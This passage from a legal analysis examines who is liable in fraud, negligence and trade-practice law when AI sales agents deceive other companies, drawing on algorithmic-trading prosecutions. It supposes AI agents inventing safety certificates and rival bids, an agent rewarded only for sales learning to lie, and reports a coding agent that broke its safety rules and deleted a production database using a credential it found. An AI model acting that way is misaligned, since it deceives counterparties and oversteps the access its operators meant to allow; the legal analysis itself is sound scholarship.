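The approach alone would also miss some deliberate frauds. If the manager in the instructed lie example had entered a fake certificate in the database, the agent would have had no information contradicting its statement. The knowledge attributed to the agent would not show fraud, so the court would have to go back to what the manager knew.

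Even if courts extended section 7.08, they could reserve punitive damages for blameworthy companies. California already does this for human employees. Under section 3294 of its Civil Code, a corporate employer generally owes punitive damages for an employee's fraud only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, authorised or approved it, or knew beforehand that the employee was unfit and consciously disregarded other people's rights. If courts applied that rule to software, a company could owe punitive damages for the ignored lies if the sales manager was senior enough, but not for the unexpected one.

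### Replacing intent with reasonableness

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two techniques that courts already use elsewhere. The first is to presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to require the people who design, maintain and use the program to act reasonably, even where the same rule would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human.

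Ayres and Balkin start with why the law considers intent. In US defamation law, for example, a public figure must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, mainly so that fear of lawsuits doesn't silence people who have something useful to say. An AI program has no liberty to protect and doesn't fear lawsuits, so Ayres and Balkin see little reason to give its users the benefit of a rule designed for human speakers.

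Under a reasonableness standard, the seller in Case 1 would be liable for the ignored lies and probably for the rewarded one, because a sensible company would not train a sales agent on signed orders alone and then never check what it wrote. The instructed lie is fraud under ordinary rules, which Ayres and Balkin would keep for people who deliberately use an AI program to produce falsehoods. The seller would not be liable for the unexpected lie, because it took reasonable care.

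Their two techniques can conflict, though. A buyer will foreseeably believe a statement about a certificate, so a court could presume that the agent intended the buyer to believe it, and hold the seller liable as its principal even for the unexpected lie. Ayres and Balkin also say that nobody should get a "reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI one. A seller would be liable if its human salesperson told the same lie, however carefully it had trained and supervised them. On that principle, reasonable care should not excuse the seller for the unexpected lie either.

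They develop their proposal through defamation and copyright, and it is less convincing for fraud in a sale. Buyers can already sue over careless statements. If carelessness also counted as fraud, the seller would face uncapped liability and possibly punitive damages for choosing a bad training score. Fear of lawsuits matters here too, because a human manager decides what the agent may discuss. A seller exposed to fraud claims might stop its agent from answering any technical questions, even those it could answer correctly.

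A claimant can also lose under a reasonableness standard. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. The court found neither negligence nor the more serious fault that a public figure must prove. The host had produced no testimony, documents or expert report showing that OpenAI was careless. In Case 1, the buyer would need evidence about how the seller trained, tested and supervised its agent, and the seller has most of it.

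### Factors that make conduct look intentional

Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without deciding whether it has a mind. They argue that the law already does this for companies. Any liability would fall on the people and companies behind the system. They suggest five factors:

- how far the system chose its own methods without human control
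- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- how risky the setting was, especially for vulnerable people

Conduct that meets the threshold for a civil claim might still fall short of what a criminal conviction requires.

Gervais and Nay tested persistence in a second experiment, in which an agent had to build a small web server while they introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent often changed its methods but never switched to a different goal. They compare this with the way criminal courts infer purpose from repeated, adaptive conduct. Such persistence is reasonable evidence that an agent was trying to complete a sale, but much weaker evidence that it knew its statement about a certificate was false, since an agent can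 pursue a sale persistently while getting its facts wrong by accident.

Four of the five factors describe the system and its setting more than the conduct of the seller's staff, so they do little to distinguish the versions of Case 1 and can even favor the wrong result. In the instructed lie, the agent shows little initiative, which weakens the argument for treating *its* conduct as intentional. That argument is stronger for the unexpected lie, even though the seller did nearly everything right, because the agent acted against its instructions and nobody can explain why. The manager's own intent settles the instructed lie, but the factors leave unclear how much the seller's precautions should count in the unexpected one.

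Opacity is the most useful of Gervais and Nay's factors, if courts apply it to evidence. They suggest that a court may draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company controls a system but cannot explain what the system did. If the sensor seller had switched off logging shortly after the first complaint, a court could reasonably infer that someone expected the logs to be damaging. The court should be more hesitant if the seller kept full logs and still cannot explain the model's output, because the model's developer cannot explain it either.

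### Adding together what different people knew

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be dishonest. Suppose an engineer at the seller knows the sensors have no certificate but has never seen the agent's messages. The sales manager reads a log in which the agent promises a certificate, and believes it. Neither is dishonest, but their combined knowledge would show that the company is telling buyers something false.

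In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. On 31 occasions a customer had used several cheques at once to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. Some employees knew about the transactions and others knew about the reporting duty. The court reasoned that companies divide knowledge among employees, so a company's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. The bank was convicted and fined $1.24 million.

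That case concerned a reporting duty, and American courts have been more cautious about fraud. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government combine innocent employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims for payment. It thought this would punish companies for something closer to carelessness.

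English courts are stricter still. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent who did not know about a bungalow's structural problems told the buyers it was in good condition. The owner knew about the problems, but the Court of Appeal held that nobody had committed fraud, because he did not know what the agent was saying and had not kept the agent ignorant in order to deceive the buyers. The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, had rejected the idea that two innocent states of mind could add up to a dishonest one.

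The facts of *Armstrong* closely resemble the unexpected lie. The seller's staff know the sensors have no certificate, just as the owner knew about the defects in his bungalow, but they don't know that the agent has told the buyer otherwise. An English court that followed *Armstrong* would find no deceit. An American court willing to combine the agent's statement with the engineer's knowledge could find that the company said something it knew was false. But that approach would make almost any false description of a company's own products fraudulent, since someone at the company usually knows the truth.

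The table compares the approaches on the assumption that a court would treat the database entry as the agent's knowledge, and that combining knowledge means combining what human employees knew.

| | Instructed lie | Ignored lies | Rewarded lie | Unexpected lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people's knowledge counts | Fraud | Probably fraud | Fraud only if someone saw the risk | No fraud |
| Agent's "knowledge" counts as the seller's | Fraud | Fraud | Fraud | Fraud |
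| Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness standard | Liable | Liable | Probably liable | Not liable |
| Gervais and Nay's factors | Liable, through the manager's own intent | Probably liable | Probably liable | Unclear |
| Employees' knowledge combined | Fraud | Probably fraud | Probably no fraud | No fraud |

The best of these approaches for deceit itself is to look at what people knew and take a realistic view of recklessness. It reserves the heaviest liability for dishonest sellers and does not require a judge to decide what a language model believed. Its main weakness is that a company may profit from its agent's lies by not looking into them.

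### Whether it pays not to look

Kolt raises a version of this objection. If a company's liability depends on how much control it had over its agent, the company can reduce that liability by supervising the agent less. The sensor seller, for example, could stop reading its agent's logs. It would then never learn about earlier lies, and a buyer would find it harder to prove fraud.

One reply is that wilful blindness counts as knowledge, an argument Gervais and Nay make about companies that decline to test their agents. But in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A manager who stops reading logs after a customer complains about a missing certificate may meet that test, but one who never suspected anything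 does not.

Another reply is that a company that fails to supervise its AI agent may be liable for negligence. The taskforce thinks a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. According to Freshfields, much depends on the supervision the company exercised or should have exercised. Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce considers developers more likely to be liable the more autonomous the system is. On this view, a company that chooses not to monitor its agent reduces its risk of fraud claims but increases its risk of negligence claims.

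Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that many scholars treat AI as uniquely disruptive and doubt that developers and deployers are liable in tort for the harm it causes. If they are right, companies would have even more reason to supervise their agents less. But Herbosch notes that human decisions are imperfect too, and courts have long judged in negligence cases whether an employer supervised its staff properly.

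Kolt's objection also applies less to a company willing to act on what it finds. A manager who discovers an invented certificate, corrects the agent and warns the affected buyers has good evidence of honesty. The incentive not to check is strongest for a company that expects to find lies and does not want to lose the sales. Such a company is already close to wilful blindness, although a buyer may struggle to prove it.

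### Criminal fraud

Prosecutors face the same difficulty and must meet a higher standard of proof. American wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. In England, section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006 requires a person to act dishonestly, to know that a statement is or might be untrue, and to intend a gain or a loss. The manager who ordered the lie could be guilty under either country's law, and the one who ignored earlier lies might be. Since September 2025, a large organisation in the UK can also commit an offence by failing to prevent a fraud meant to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures in place. But an employee, agent or other associated *person* must have committed the underlying fraud, so a lie for which no human was criminally responsible does not appear to count. Gervais and Nay would use criminal law as a backstop against people who recklessly deploy dangerous systems, and leave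 most other cases to civil claims and regulators. They would not convict the software itself, because it cannot meaningfully be blamed or punished.

### Negligent misrepresentation as the fallback

A buyer that cannot prove dishonesty can instead allege that the seller was careless. Under section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a business that supplies false information to guide others in their transactions is liable if it failed to take reasonable care and they justifiably relied on the information. In the ignored lies, the seller was careless to leave the agent running. In the rewarded lie, it was careless to train the agent on sales alone without any checks. The seller in the unexpected lie has a good defence.

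Whether a company can sue for negligent misrepresentation depends heavily on the state. New York requires a special relationship between the parties, which two companies bargaining at arm's length usually lack. Some other states limit the claim largely to suits against businesses that supply information professionally, such as accountants, so a manufacturer describing its own sensors may not be liable. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss when the parties have a contract.

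Damages for negligent misrepresentation are usually lower than for fraud. Suppose the buyer paid $490,000 for sensors that would have been worth $520,000 if certified, but are worth only $150,000 uncertified. Under the Restatement, a buyer claiming negligent misrepresentation can recover the price minus the actual value, or $340,000, plus other losses from relying on the statement. For fraud in a business deal, it may instead recover the promised value minus the actual value, or $370,000, plus those other losses.

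English law has a similar claim for negligent misstatement, but a claimant suing the other party to the contract is usually better off using section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act. The negligence claim is more useful against someone else, such as a sales firm whose AI agent negotiated for the seller. The barrister Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, argues that the principles for careless human statements should apply equally to chatbots. He relies on two 2021 decisions of the UK Supreme Court, *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* and *Khan v Meadows*, which tie the extent of an adviser's duty to the purpose of the advice. A buyer asks about a safety certificate to find out whether it can lawfully use the sensors, so the cost of replacing uncertified ones falls within that purpose, but a later fall in the market price of sensors does not.

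In Case 1, an American buyer who has no fraud or negligence claim can still seek rescission or bring a warranty claim, neither of which requires fault.

The buyer in Case 2 is in a weaker position. Suppose the seller's agent invented a rival bid that led the buyer to pay an extra $30,000, and the seller had trained the agent on signed orders alone. The sensors are as described, so a buyer that wants to keep them has neither of those remedies. In England, it could claim the $30,000 under section 2(1), because the seller had no reasonable ground to believe the bid existed. In New York, it would probably have to prove fraud, and if nobody at the seller recognised the risk that the agent would lie, the buyer could well recover nothing.

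## Trading programs that mislead other programs: what the cases decided

The closest court decisions on one program misleading another come from financial markets. Programs there have traded with each other for decades, often faster than a person could follow. By 2017 most commodities trading took place this way, as Ripple (2017) noted in *United States v. Michael Coscia*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago. The programs use each other's orders as information about prices. A rush of orders to buy copper, for example, suggests that the price is about to rise, so other programs raise their prices. A trader can profit by sending orders that mislead the other programs, and courts have had to decide when that is a crime.

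The four cases below are prosecutions in which the courts had to decide what counts as a falsehood when a program receives it. That question also matters when one company's AI agent writes to another's. People planned the scheme in each case, so the courts did not have to decide whether a program can intend anything.

### Orders placed to be cancelled

In 2011 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, used programs that placed buy and sell orders at the same time. To buy copper cheaply, for example, a program would place a small order to buy just below the market price and several large orders to sell. Other traders, many of them using programs, took the large orders as a sign of heavy selling and lowered their prices, which filled the small order. Coscia's program then cancelled the large orders and did the reverse to sell the copper at a higher price. He repeated this tens of thousands of times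 in less than three months and made $1.4 million, according to LexBlog.

US law calls this spoofing, which the Commodity Exchange Act defines as placing a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before it trades. A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison, according to Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017). The appeals court upheld the convictions.

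Coscia argued that the definition of spoofing was too vague, since honest traders often cancel orders. Some lawful orders are even cancelled automatically, for example if nobody can fill them immediately. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* explains that the judges distinguished these orders from spoofing because they are still meant to trade under some conditions. Coscia's program, by contrast, cancelled his large orders after a set time, once the small orders had gone through, or as soon as anyone filled one of the large orders.

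These settings were also evidence of Coscia's intent. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" (Cleary Gottlieb, *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction*, 2017). The trading records fitted that account, since other traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of the large ones.

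Coscia also argued that his large orders were real, because anyone quick enough could have accepted one. The judges answered that the scheme was deceitful because he already meant to cancel the orders when he placed them. An order implies that the trader is willing to trade, so it can mislead even if it contains no false statement.

A buyer's agent could do something similar in the sensor trade by ordering 100,000 sensors to get a bulk price of $43, taking the first 10,000, and canceling the rest under a clause that allows it. The buyer would save $60,000 against the list price. If it never meant to take the other 90,000, its order would be misleading in the same way as Coscia's. The seller would not need a spoofing statute, because contract law treats a promise as misleading if the person making it does not intend to keep it. But the seller would need evidence of what the buyer intended,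 and there may be no testimony like Park's if the buyer's agent came up with the idea.

### Two day traders and a predictable program

Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, two Norwegian day traders, separately worked out how a program run by the US broker Timber Hill set its share prices. The program raised its price after each purchase and lowered it after each sale, by the same amount whether the trade was large or small. In a simplified example, a trader owns 5,000 shares and the program raises its price by 0.10 kroner after every purchase. The trader buys 100 shares five times, which raises the price by 0.50 kroner, and then sells the 5,000 shares to the program in one trade for 2,500 kroner more than they would have brought in at the start.

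Larsen told a newspaper that he had not set out to trick the program. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," he said, according to Information Age. Prosecutors charged both men with manipulating the prices of shares listed in Oslo. In 2010 a court convicted them, fined them and gave them suspended prison sentences.

An appeal court cleared the day traders, the prosecutors appealed, and in 2012 Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them by three votes to two. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* reports that the court found they had acted with full transparency. Two expert witnesses had described the trading as common market practice, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*.

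The Norwegians meant their small orders to go through, unlike Coscia's large ones. They paid for the shares and would have lost money if the program had stopped responding as they expected. Timber Hill's program received accurate information about each trade but made a poor inference from it.

### A loan from Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform that automatically lent money to users who had enough collateral on the platform. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of the platform's own token, MNGO. This raised the value of contracts he held that were tied to the token, and he borrowed about $110 million against them.

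In 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud carried out by electronic communication). In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that New York was the right place to try them. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no evidence that Eisenberg had told Mango anything false.

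Prosecutors argued that by using the platform's "borrow" function, Eisenberg implied that he would repay and that his collateral was valuable. The judge rejected both points, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that "borrow" obliged Eisenberg to repay. The function could just as well have been labeled "access collateral". The platform had also "automatically measured" the collateral's actual value, so Eisenberg had not misstated it.

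The point about collateral is less convincing than the one about repayment. Mango's software read the market price correctly, but Eisenberg had created that price by trading with himself. It is as if someone sold a painting between two of their own companies for $1 million, then invited a bank to look up the last sale price. The bank would find an accurate record of a sale staged to mislead it.

Eisenberg had also traded MNGO on other exchanges. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge assessed those trades by their effect on the wider market and did not consider what Mango's software allowed relevant to them. Steps taken to prepare for a transaction can therefore be unlawful even if a platform's software permits the transaction itself.

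The prosecutors appealed, and in December 2025 they argued that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also compared the lending algorithm to the software that banks use to approve loans, and noted that people controlled it and had paused it in response to Eisenberg's scheme. The comparison is fair in one respect, since having a computer read a loan form doesn't make it acceptable to lie on it. But a dishonest loan applicant usually gives false answers to questions about income and debts, and Mango's software didn't require Eisenberg to answer any such questions.

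### Bait for trading bots

Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, records transactions in blocks, adding one about every 12 seconds. The order of transactions within a block affects their prices, and some trading bots profit from this. In a "sandwich" trade, a bot detects a pending purchase of a thinly traded token, buys the token first, lets the other purchase push the price up, and sells immediately. The trade fails if somebody changes the order of the transactions before the block is final.

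In April 2023 the brothers James and Anton Peraire-Bueno used that weakness against three bot operators. The scheme had four steps:

1. The brothers ran several validators, the computers that take turns adding blocks. When one of them was due to add a block, they submitted eight bait transactions that appeared to be purchases of thinly traded tokens.
2. The bots bought about $25 million worth of the tokens, expecting to resell them moments later.
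3. A relay, a program that passes proposed blocks to validators, was supposed to keep the block's contents hidden until the validator committed to it by signing a summary called a header. The brothers' validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and revealed the contents.
4. The brothers replaced their bait purchases with sales, so the bots' money went to them and the bots were left with tokens they could not resell.

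Prosecutors at the MIT MEV trial showed an example in which a bot exchanged $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25 (Chowdhary, 2026, *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*).

The brothers faced charges of wire fraud and related conspiracies. After a three-week trial, the jurors deliberated for three days without agreeing, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). The brothers then asked her to acquit them.

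The hearing dealt partly with whether a proposed transaction is a promise. James's lawyer said the bait transactions contained no promise about the order in which they would appear, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. The network had automatically penalised the brothers for the faulty signature, and the judge asked whether that penalty worked like a rule. The lawyer called it a "disincentive". The prosecutor replied that nearly every step was meant to trick the bots, and that MEV-Boost, the software connecting validators to relays, was designed to stop validators from modifying blocks, according to its specifications. Its makers had also fixed the bug within 24 hours, which suggests that they did not consider the brothers' move legitimate.

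On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers on every count. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the person or system receiving it. Clarke found that the false fields in the header "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", Chowdhary reports. The relay would have revealed the same contents if the fields had been correct. Clarke also found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions, which "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. She stressed that she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or committed another crime.

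The zeros in the header led other computers on the network to reject the faulty block, which gave the brothers time to publish their own version. But the plan worked because those computers detected the error, so it is hard to say they were deceived. The prosecutors had a better argument about the bait, since the bots acted on purchases that the brothers planned to withdraw. Coscia's decoys worked in much the same way, and a different judge might have seen the bait as an implied statement too.

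The acquittal is almost certainly final, because the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has failed to agree. Prosecutors could appeal in Eisenberg's case because his jury had reached a guilty verdict, which a higher court could restore.

### Exploiting a program and lying to it

The results are consistent with a distinction between exploiting how a program works and giving it false information that changes what it does. No court has stated the rule in those terms, and the cases come from two countries and involve different offences.

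| | What the other program received | Was it false? | Did the falsehood change what the program did? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | Large orders he meant to cancel | Yes, by implication | Yes | Convicted |
| Larsen and Veiby | Small trades that went through | No, on the majority's view | No falsehood found | Acquitted |
| Eisenberg | A request to borrow against inflated assets | No, on the trial judge's view | No falsehood found | Acquitted of wire fraud; prosecutors appealed |
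| Peraire-Bueno | A header with two false fields | Yes | No | Acquitted |

The question about the program's behaviour closely resembles Judge Seymour's test in *FleetPro*, which was whether a machine was set up to treat false information differently from true information. An English judge in a civil case and an American judge in a criminal case considered much the same question, but one found a misrepresentation and the other did not.

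The distinction would leave the sensor companies room for hard bargaining. If the buyer's agent detects that the seller's agent always agrees to meet halfway, it can answer the $49 list price with an offer of $36 and settle at $42.50. The buyer has then exploited a predictable program, much as the Norwegians did, but has said nothing false. If its agent also cites a nonexistent $36 offer from another manufacturer, the buyer has made a false statement that may have helped lower the price.

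The false certificate in Case 1 and the invented discount in Case 3 also count as unlawful deception if they affected the other agent's decision. In Case 4 the buyer's agent only accepts a mistaken price, which is exploitation. The seller may still be able to get out of the contract under the law of mistake, though Quoine tried this against B2C2 and failed.

**Trades can carry implied messages.** The distinction is hardest to apply when nobody uses words. If Coscia's orders implied that he wanted to trade, the Norwegians' small purchases arguably implied that they thought the shares were worth buying, though they were buying to move the price. The best answer is that the Norwegians took a real risk with each purchase, whereas Coscia designed his program to avoid having his large orders filled. This is only a difference of degree, and two of the five Norwegian judges disagreed with the result.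 Eisenberg's trades with himself fall somewhere in between. They went through, but because he was on both sides, they were little evidence of what anyone else would pay.

**Users of careless software get less protection.** The case against the Peraire-Buenos would have been stronger if the relay had checked the header and wrongly accepted it. A false statement that a program ignores has not caused the loss, just as a buyer who never reads a brochure cannot blame the errors in it. The result may still seem perverse, but that objection is even weaker for AI agents, because a language model processes the whole message and almost any sentence might affect its reply. The deceived company will usually have trouble proving that the false sentence did affect the reply, and perhaps could do so by rerunning its agent without it.

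Some supporters of cryptocurrency think people should be free to do whatever a platform's code allows. The advocacy group Coin Center (2025) told the court in the brothers' case that "honest validation" on a blockchain is a mathematical check, not a legal or moral judgment. Blockworks reported that the defence compared the scheme to stealing a base in baseball.

This argument has some force on a network where the participants can read the code and have agreed to nothing else. Clarke herself described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The argument makes little sense for AI agents that negotiate in ordinary language. Nobody can read a language model's rules to learn which false statements it will accept, so a company that uses one has not agreed to be told those statements. If a deception were lawful whenever the software accepted it, every successful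 lie to an AI agent would be lawful. The argument has limits even in cryptocurrency. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that another Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a man of fraud and money laundering over funds taken from a crypto exchange.

### What does not carry over to a negotiated sale

Legislators wrote special offences for financial markets because a false signal there can mislead thousands of traders at once. Prosecutors can prove spoofing without showing that any particular trader relied on the order or lost money. The part of the commodities-fraud statute that Coscia broke requires only a scheme to defraud, not a false statement. No similar offence covers an order for industrial sensors. A company deceived in such an order must show that it relied on a false statement, and to recover damages it must also prove a loss.

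In other ways the company has an easier task than a prosecutor. It does not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and it may be able to cancel the contract without proving that anyone meant to deceive it. The acquittals in New York therefore do not show that a civil claim on similar facts would fail. The point about the relay would still apply, though, because American prosecutors need to show only that a falsehood was capable of influencing its target, while a civil claimant must show that it actually did. A statement that was incapable of influencing its target would therefore fail both tests.

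These cases involved human planning, so they are a poor guide to whose intent counts when an agent deceives without being told to. Coscia told Park what he wanted, and prosecutors said that the Peraire-Buenos had plotted for months. The sensor companies, by contrast, told nobody to lie. An agent rewarded only for profit might discover that large orders, quickly cancelled, move other programs' prices, and no programmer could then testify to having been asked for a decoy. The closest evidence of intent would be the agent's instructions, the score used to train it, and what its deployer did after seeing the first cancelled orders. *Coscia* still helps because the judges were willing to infer a purpose from a program's settings. If a buyer had set its ordering system to cancel the balance of every bulk order once the discounted sensors arrived, a court could draw a similar inference about the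 buyer, whatever its agent said in its messages.

Traders on an exchange also communicate very little. An order gives a price and a quantity, so the courts had to work out what, if anything, it implied. Negotiating agents exchange sentences, and "these sensors hold a safety certificate" is plainly a statement of fact, so a court can find it false without working out what it implied. A seller that sends that sentence in answer to one identified buyer's question also has a much weaker excuse than a trader who posts an order for anyone to interpret. On this point, the sensor buyer in Case 1 is in a stronger position than the prosecutors were in any of the four cases.

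## Consumer-protection and unfair-trading law between businesses

A company suing for deceit must prove that the other side knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A company suing under a law against misleading trade practices usually doesn't have to prove this. A business can break such a law through a false statement that none of its staff knew about, so a court may never have to decide what an AI agent intended. That would help the New York buyer in Case 2, which paid an extra $30,000 because of an invented rival bid and cannot show that anyone at the seller was dishonest. But legislators wrote most of these laws to protect consumers, and many give a deceived business no right to sue.

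### The FTC's test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct. Under the test the agency adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company knew the claim was false or that the claim misled anyone. The agency restated the test in July 2026 in a proposed policy statement on AI, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

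Businesses can count as consumers under this test. In *FTC v. IFC Credit Corp.* (2008), a federal court in Illinois rejected a finance company's argument that section 5 did not protect the small businesses and non-profits whose equipment leases it had bought. In 2022 a federal judge in Georgia found that FleetCor, which sells fuel cards to businesses, had deceived its customers about savings and fees. In 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, alleging that it had misled small businesses about software meant to replace their sales staff. The FTC (2026) told a Senate committee that its enforcement should benefit small businesses and domestic manufacturers.

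The FTC may bring a case only in the public interest, and in *FTC v. Klesner* (1929) the Supreme Court rejected one because it was a private dispute between two sellers of window shades. One false statement about one $490,000 order would probably not justify a federal case, but an agent repeating an invented certificate to 3,000 buyers might.

Even then, the buyers might get no money. They cannot sue under section 5 themselves, and since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the FTC can no longer recover victims' losses by its quickest route to court. If the deception breaks no specific FTC rule, the agency must first win an administrative order, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC can order the seller to stop without proving this or the seller's actual state of mind.

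### Ferguson's view of AI agents

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson argued against treating AI agents as independent actors. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He added that when AI companies had blamed a system for escaping their control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions.

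Brinsa notes that these remarks are not law. They also do not quite fit the sensor deal, because neither company told its agent to lie. Brinsa gives a closer example. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, in about nine seconds. The agent broke its written safety rules, but a credential it had found in a file let it delete the data. Brinsa argues that people had supplied that access, whatever the instructions said. The sensor seller likewise gave its agent the means to describe products to buyers. Section 5 does not require an instruction to deceive, so the seller could be responsible for the false certificate even if it had told the agent to be truthful.

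Ferguson has been more lenient towards developers. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He thought the supplier of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer had an illegal purpose. In December 2025 the agency cancelled its order against Rytr. On the day of his dissent, however, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. Holland & Knight (2026) describe the resulting "dual approach", in which the agency takes less action over what AI products can do but continues to pursue false claims about them.

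The present FTC is therefore unlikely to pursue a developer just because its negotiating agent sometimes lies. The developer would be at more risk if it had advertised the agent as truthful and a small company had bought it because of that claim. The proposed policy statement also concerns whether developers deliver what they promise. According to the FTC, a company that distorts its system's output for undisclosed ideological reasons may be deceiving its customers.

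The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation reportedly covers safety controls, consumer data and agents that operated outside their test environments. These issues are quite different from an agent lying in a negotiation. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Ferguson had told Congress in April that the FTC should not become a general AI regulator.

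### Which companies can sue under state law

Every US state has its own law against deceptive practices, and a company's right to sue depends heavily on which state's law applies.

Massachusetts is among the most generous to business plaintiffs. Under chapter 93A, section 11, of its General Laws, one business can sue another over an unfair or deceptive practice that cost it money. The plaintiff can recover its actual loss without proving intent, but judges expect businesses to tolerate more than consumers must. In one well-known decision, the court asked whether the conduct would raise an eyebrow among people used to "the rough and tumble of the world of commerce". In *VMark Software v. EMC* (1994), a software supplier had carelessly misdescribed its product to a large corporate customer. The appeals court held the supplier liable for misrepresentation but not under chapter 93A.

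If the violation was knowing or wilful, a Massachusetts court must at least double the damages and may triple them. The buyer in Case 2 could then receive between $60,000 and $90,000 for its $30,000 loss. To get that much, it would have to prove that the seller knew what its agent was doing, the same difficulty it would face in a fraud claim. The seller can also defeat the claim by showing that the deception did not occur "primarily and substantially" in Massachusetts. Judges look for the dispute's centre of gravity, so the companies' offices and the place of the loss should matter more than the location of the servers that ran the agents.

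Texas lets businesses sue under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act but excludes any business that has assets of $25 million or more, or that is owned or controlled by a company of that size. It also excludes deals worth more than $500,000. The $490,000 sensor order falls just under that limit, although a second order for the same project could take the total over it. The claimant must have bought or sought to buy goods or services, so a Texas seller that lost money because a buyer invented a budget could not use the Act.

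Some states protect only consumers in the everyday sense. In Pennsylvania, a private claimant must have bought or leased something mainly for personal, family or household use, and Ohio's main statute has a similar limit. New York does not require the claimant to be an individual, but the practice must be aimed at consumers generally. In *Oswego Laborers' v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995), the state's highest court said that private contract disputes "unique to the parties" fall outside the statute. A dispute over a negotiated order for 10,000 sensors looks like that kind of dispute, so the New York buyer in Case 2 probably still has no remedy.

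A competitor may have a claim when the deceived buyer does not. The federal Lanham Act prohibits false statements about goods in commercial advertising or promotion, and a claimant need not prove intent. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited these claims to businesses that suffer harm to their sales or reputation, and said that a company misled into buying an inferior product does not qualify. In Case 1, a rival whose sensors really are certified could sue for the lost order, but would have to show that the agent's message counted as advertising or promotion. One private message usually would not count, but the same claim sent to most buyers in a small industry could.

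### The rules in Europe and the UK

The EU has separate rules against misleading consumers and misleading businesses. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) applies to traders' dealings with consumers, so it does not cover the sensor order. It also leaves the validity of contracts to other law.

Directive 2006/114/EC protects traders from misleading advertising. Advertising includes any statement a business makes to promote the supply of goods or services. Such a statement is misleading if it is likely to deceive the people it reaches and so to affect their economic behaviour or harm a competitor. A court can order the business to stop without proof of loss, intention or negligence. The seller's claim about a certificate seems to count as advertising because it was made to sell sensors. An invented budget does not, because the buyer was not promoting anything.

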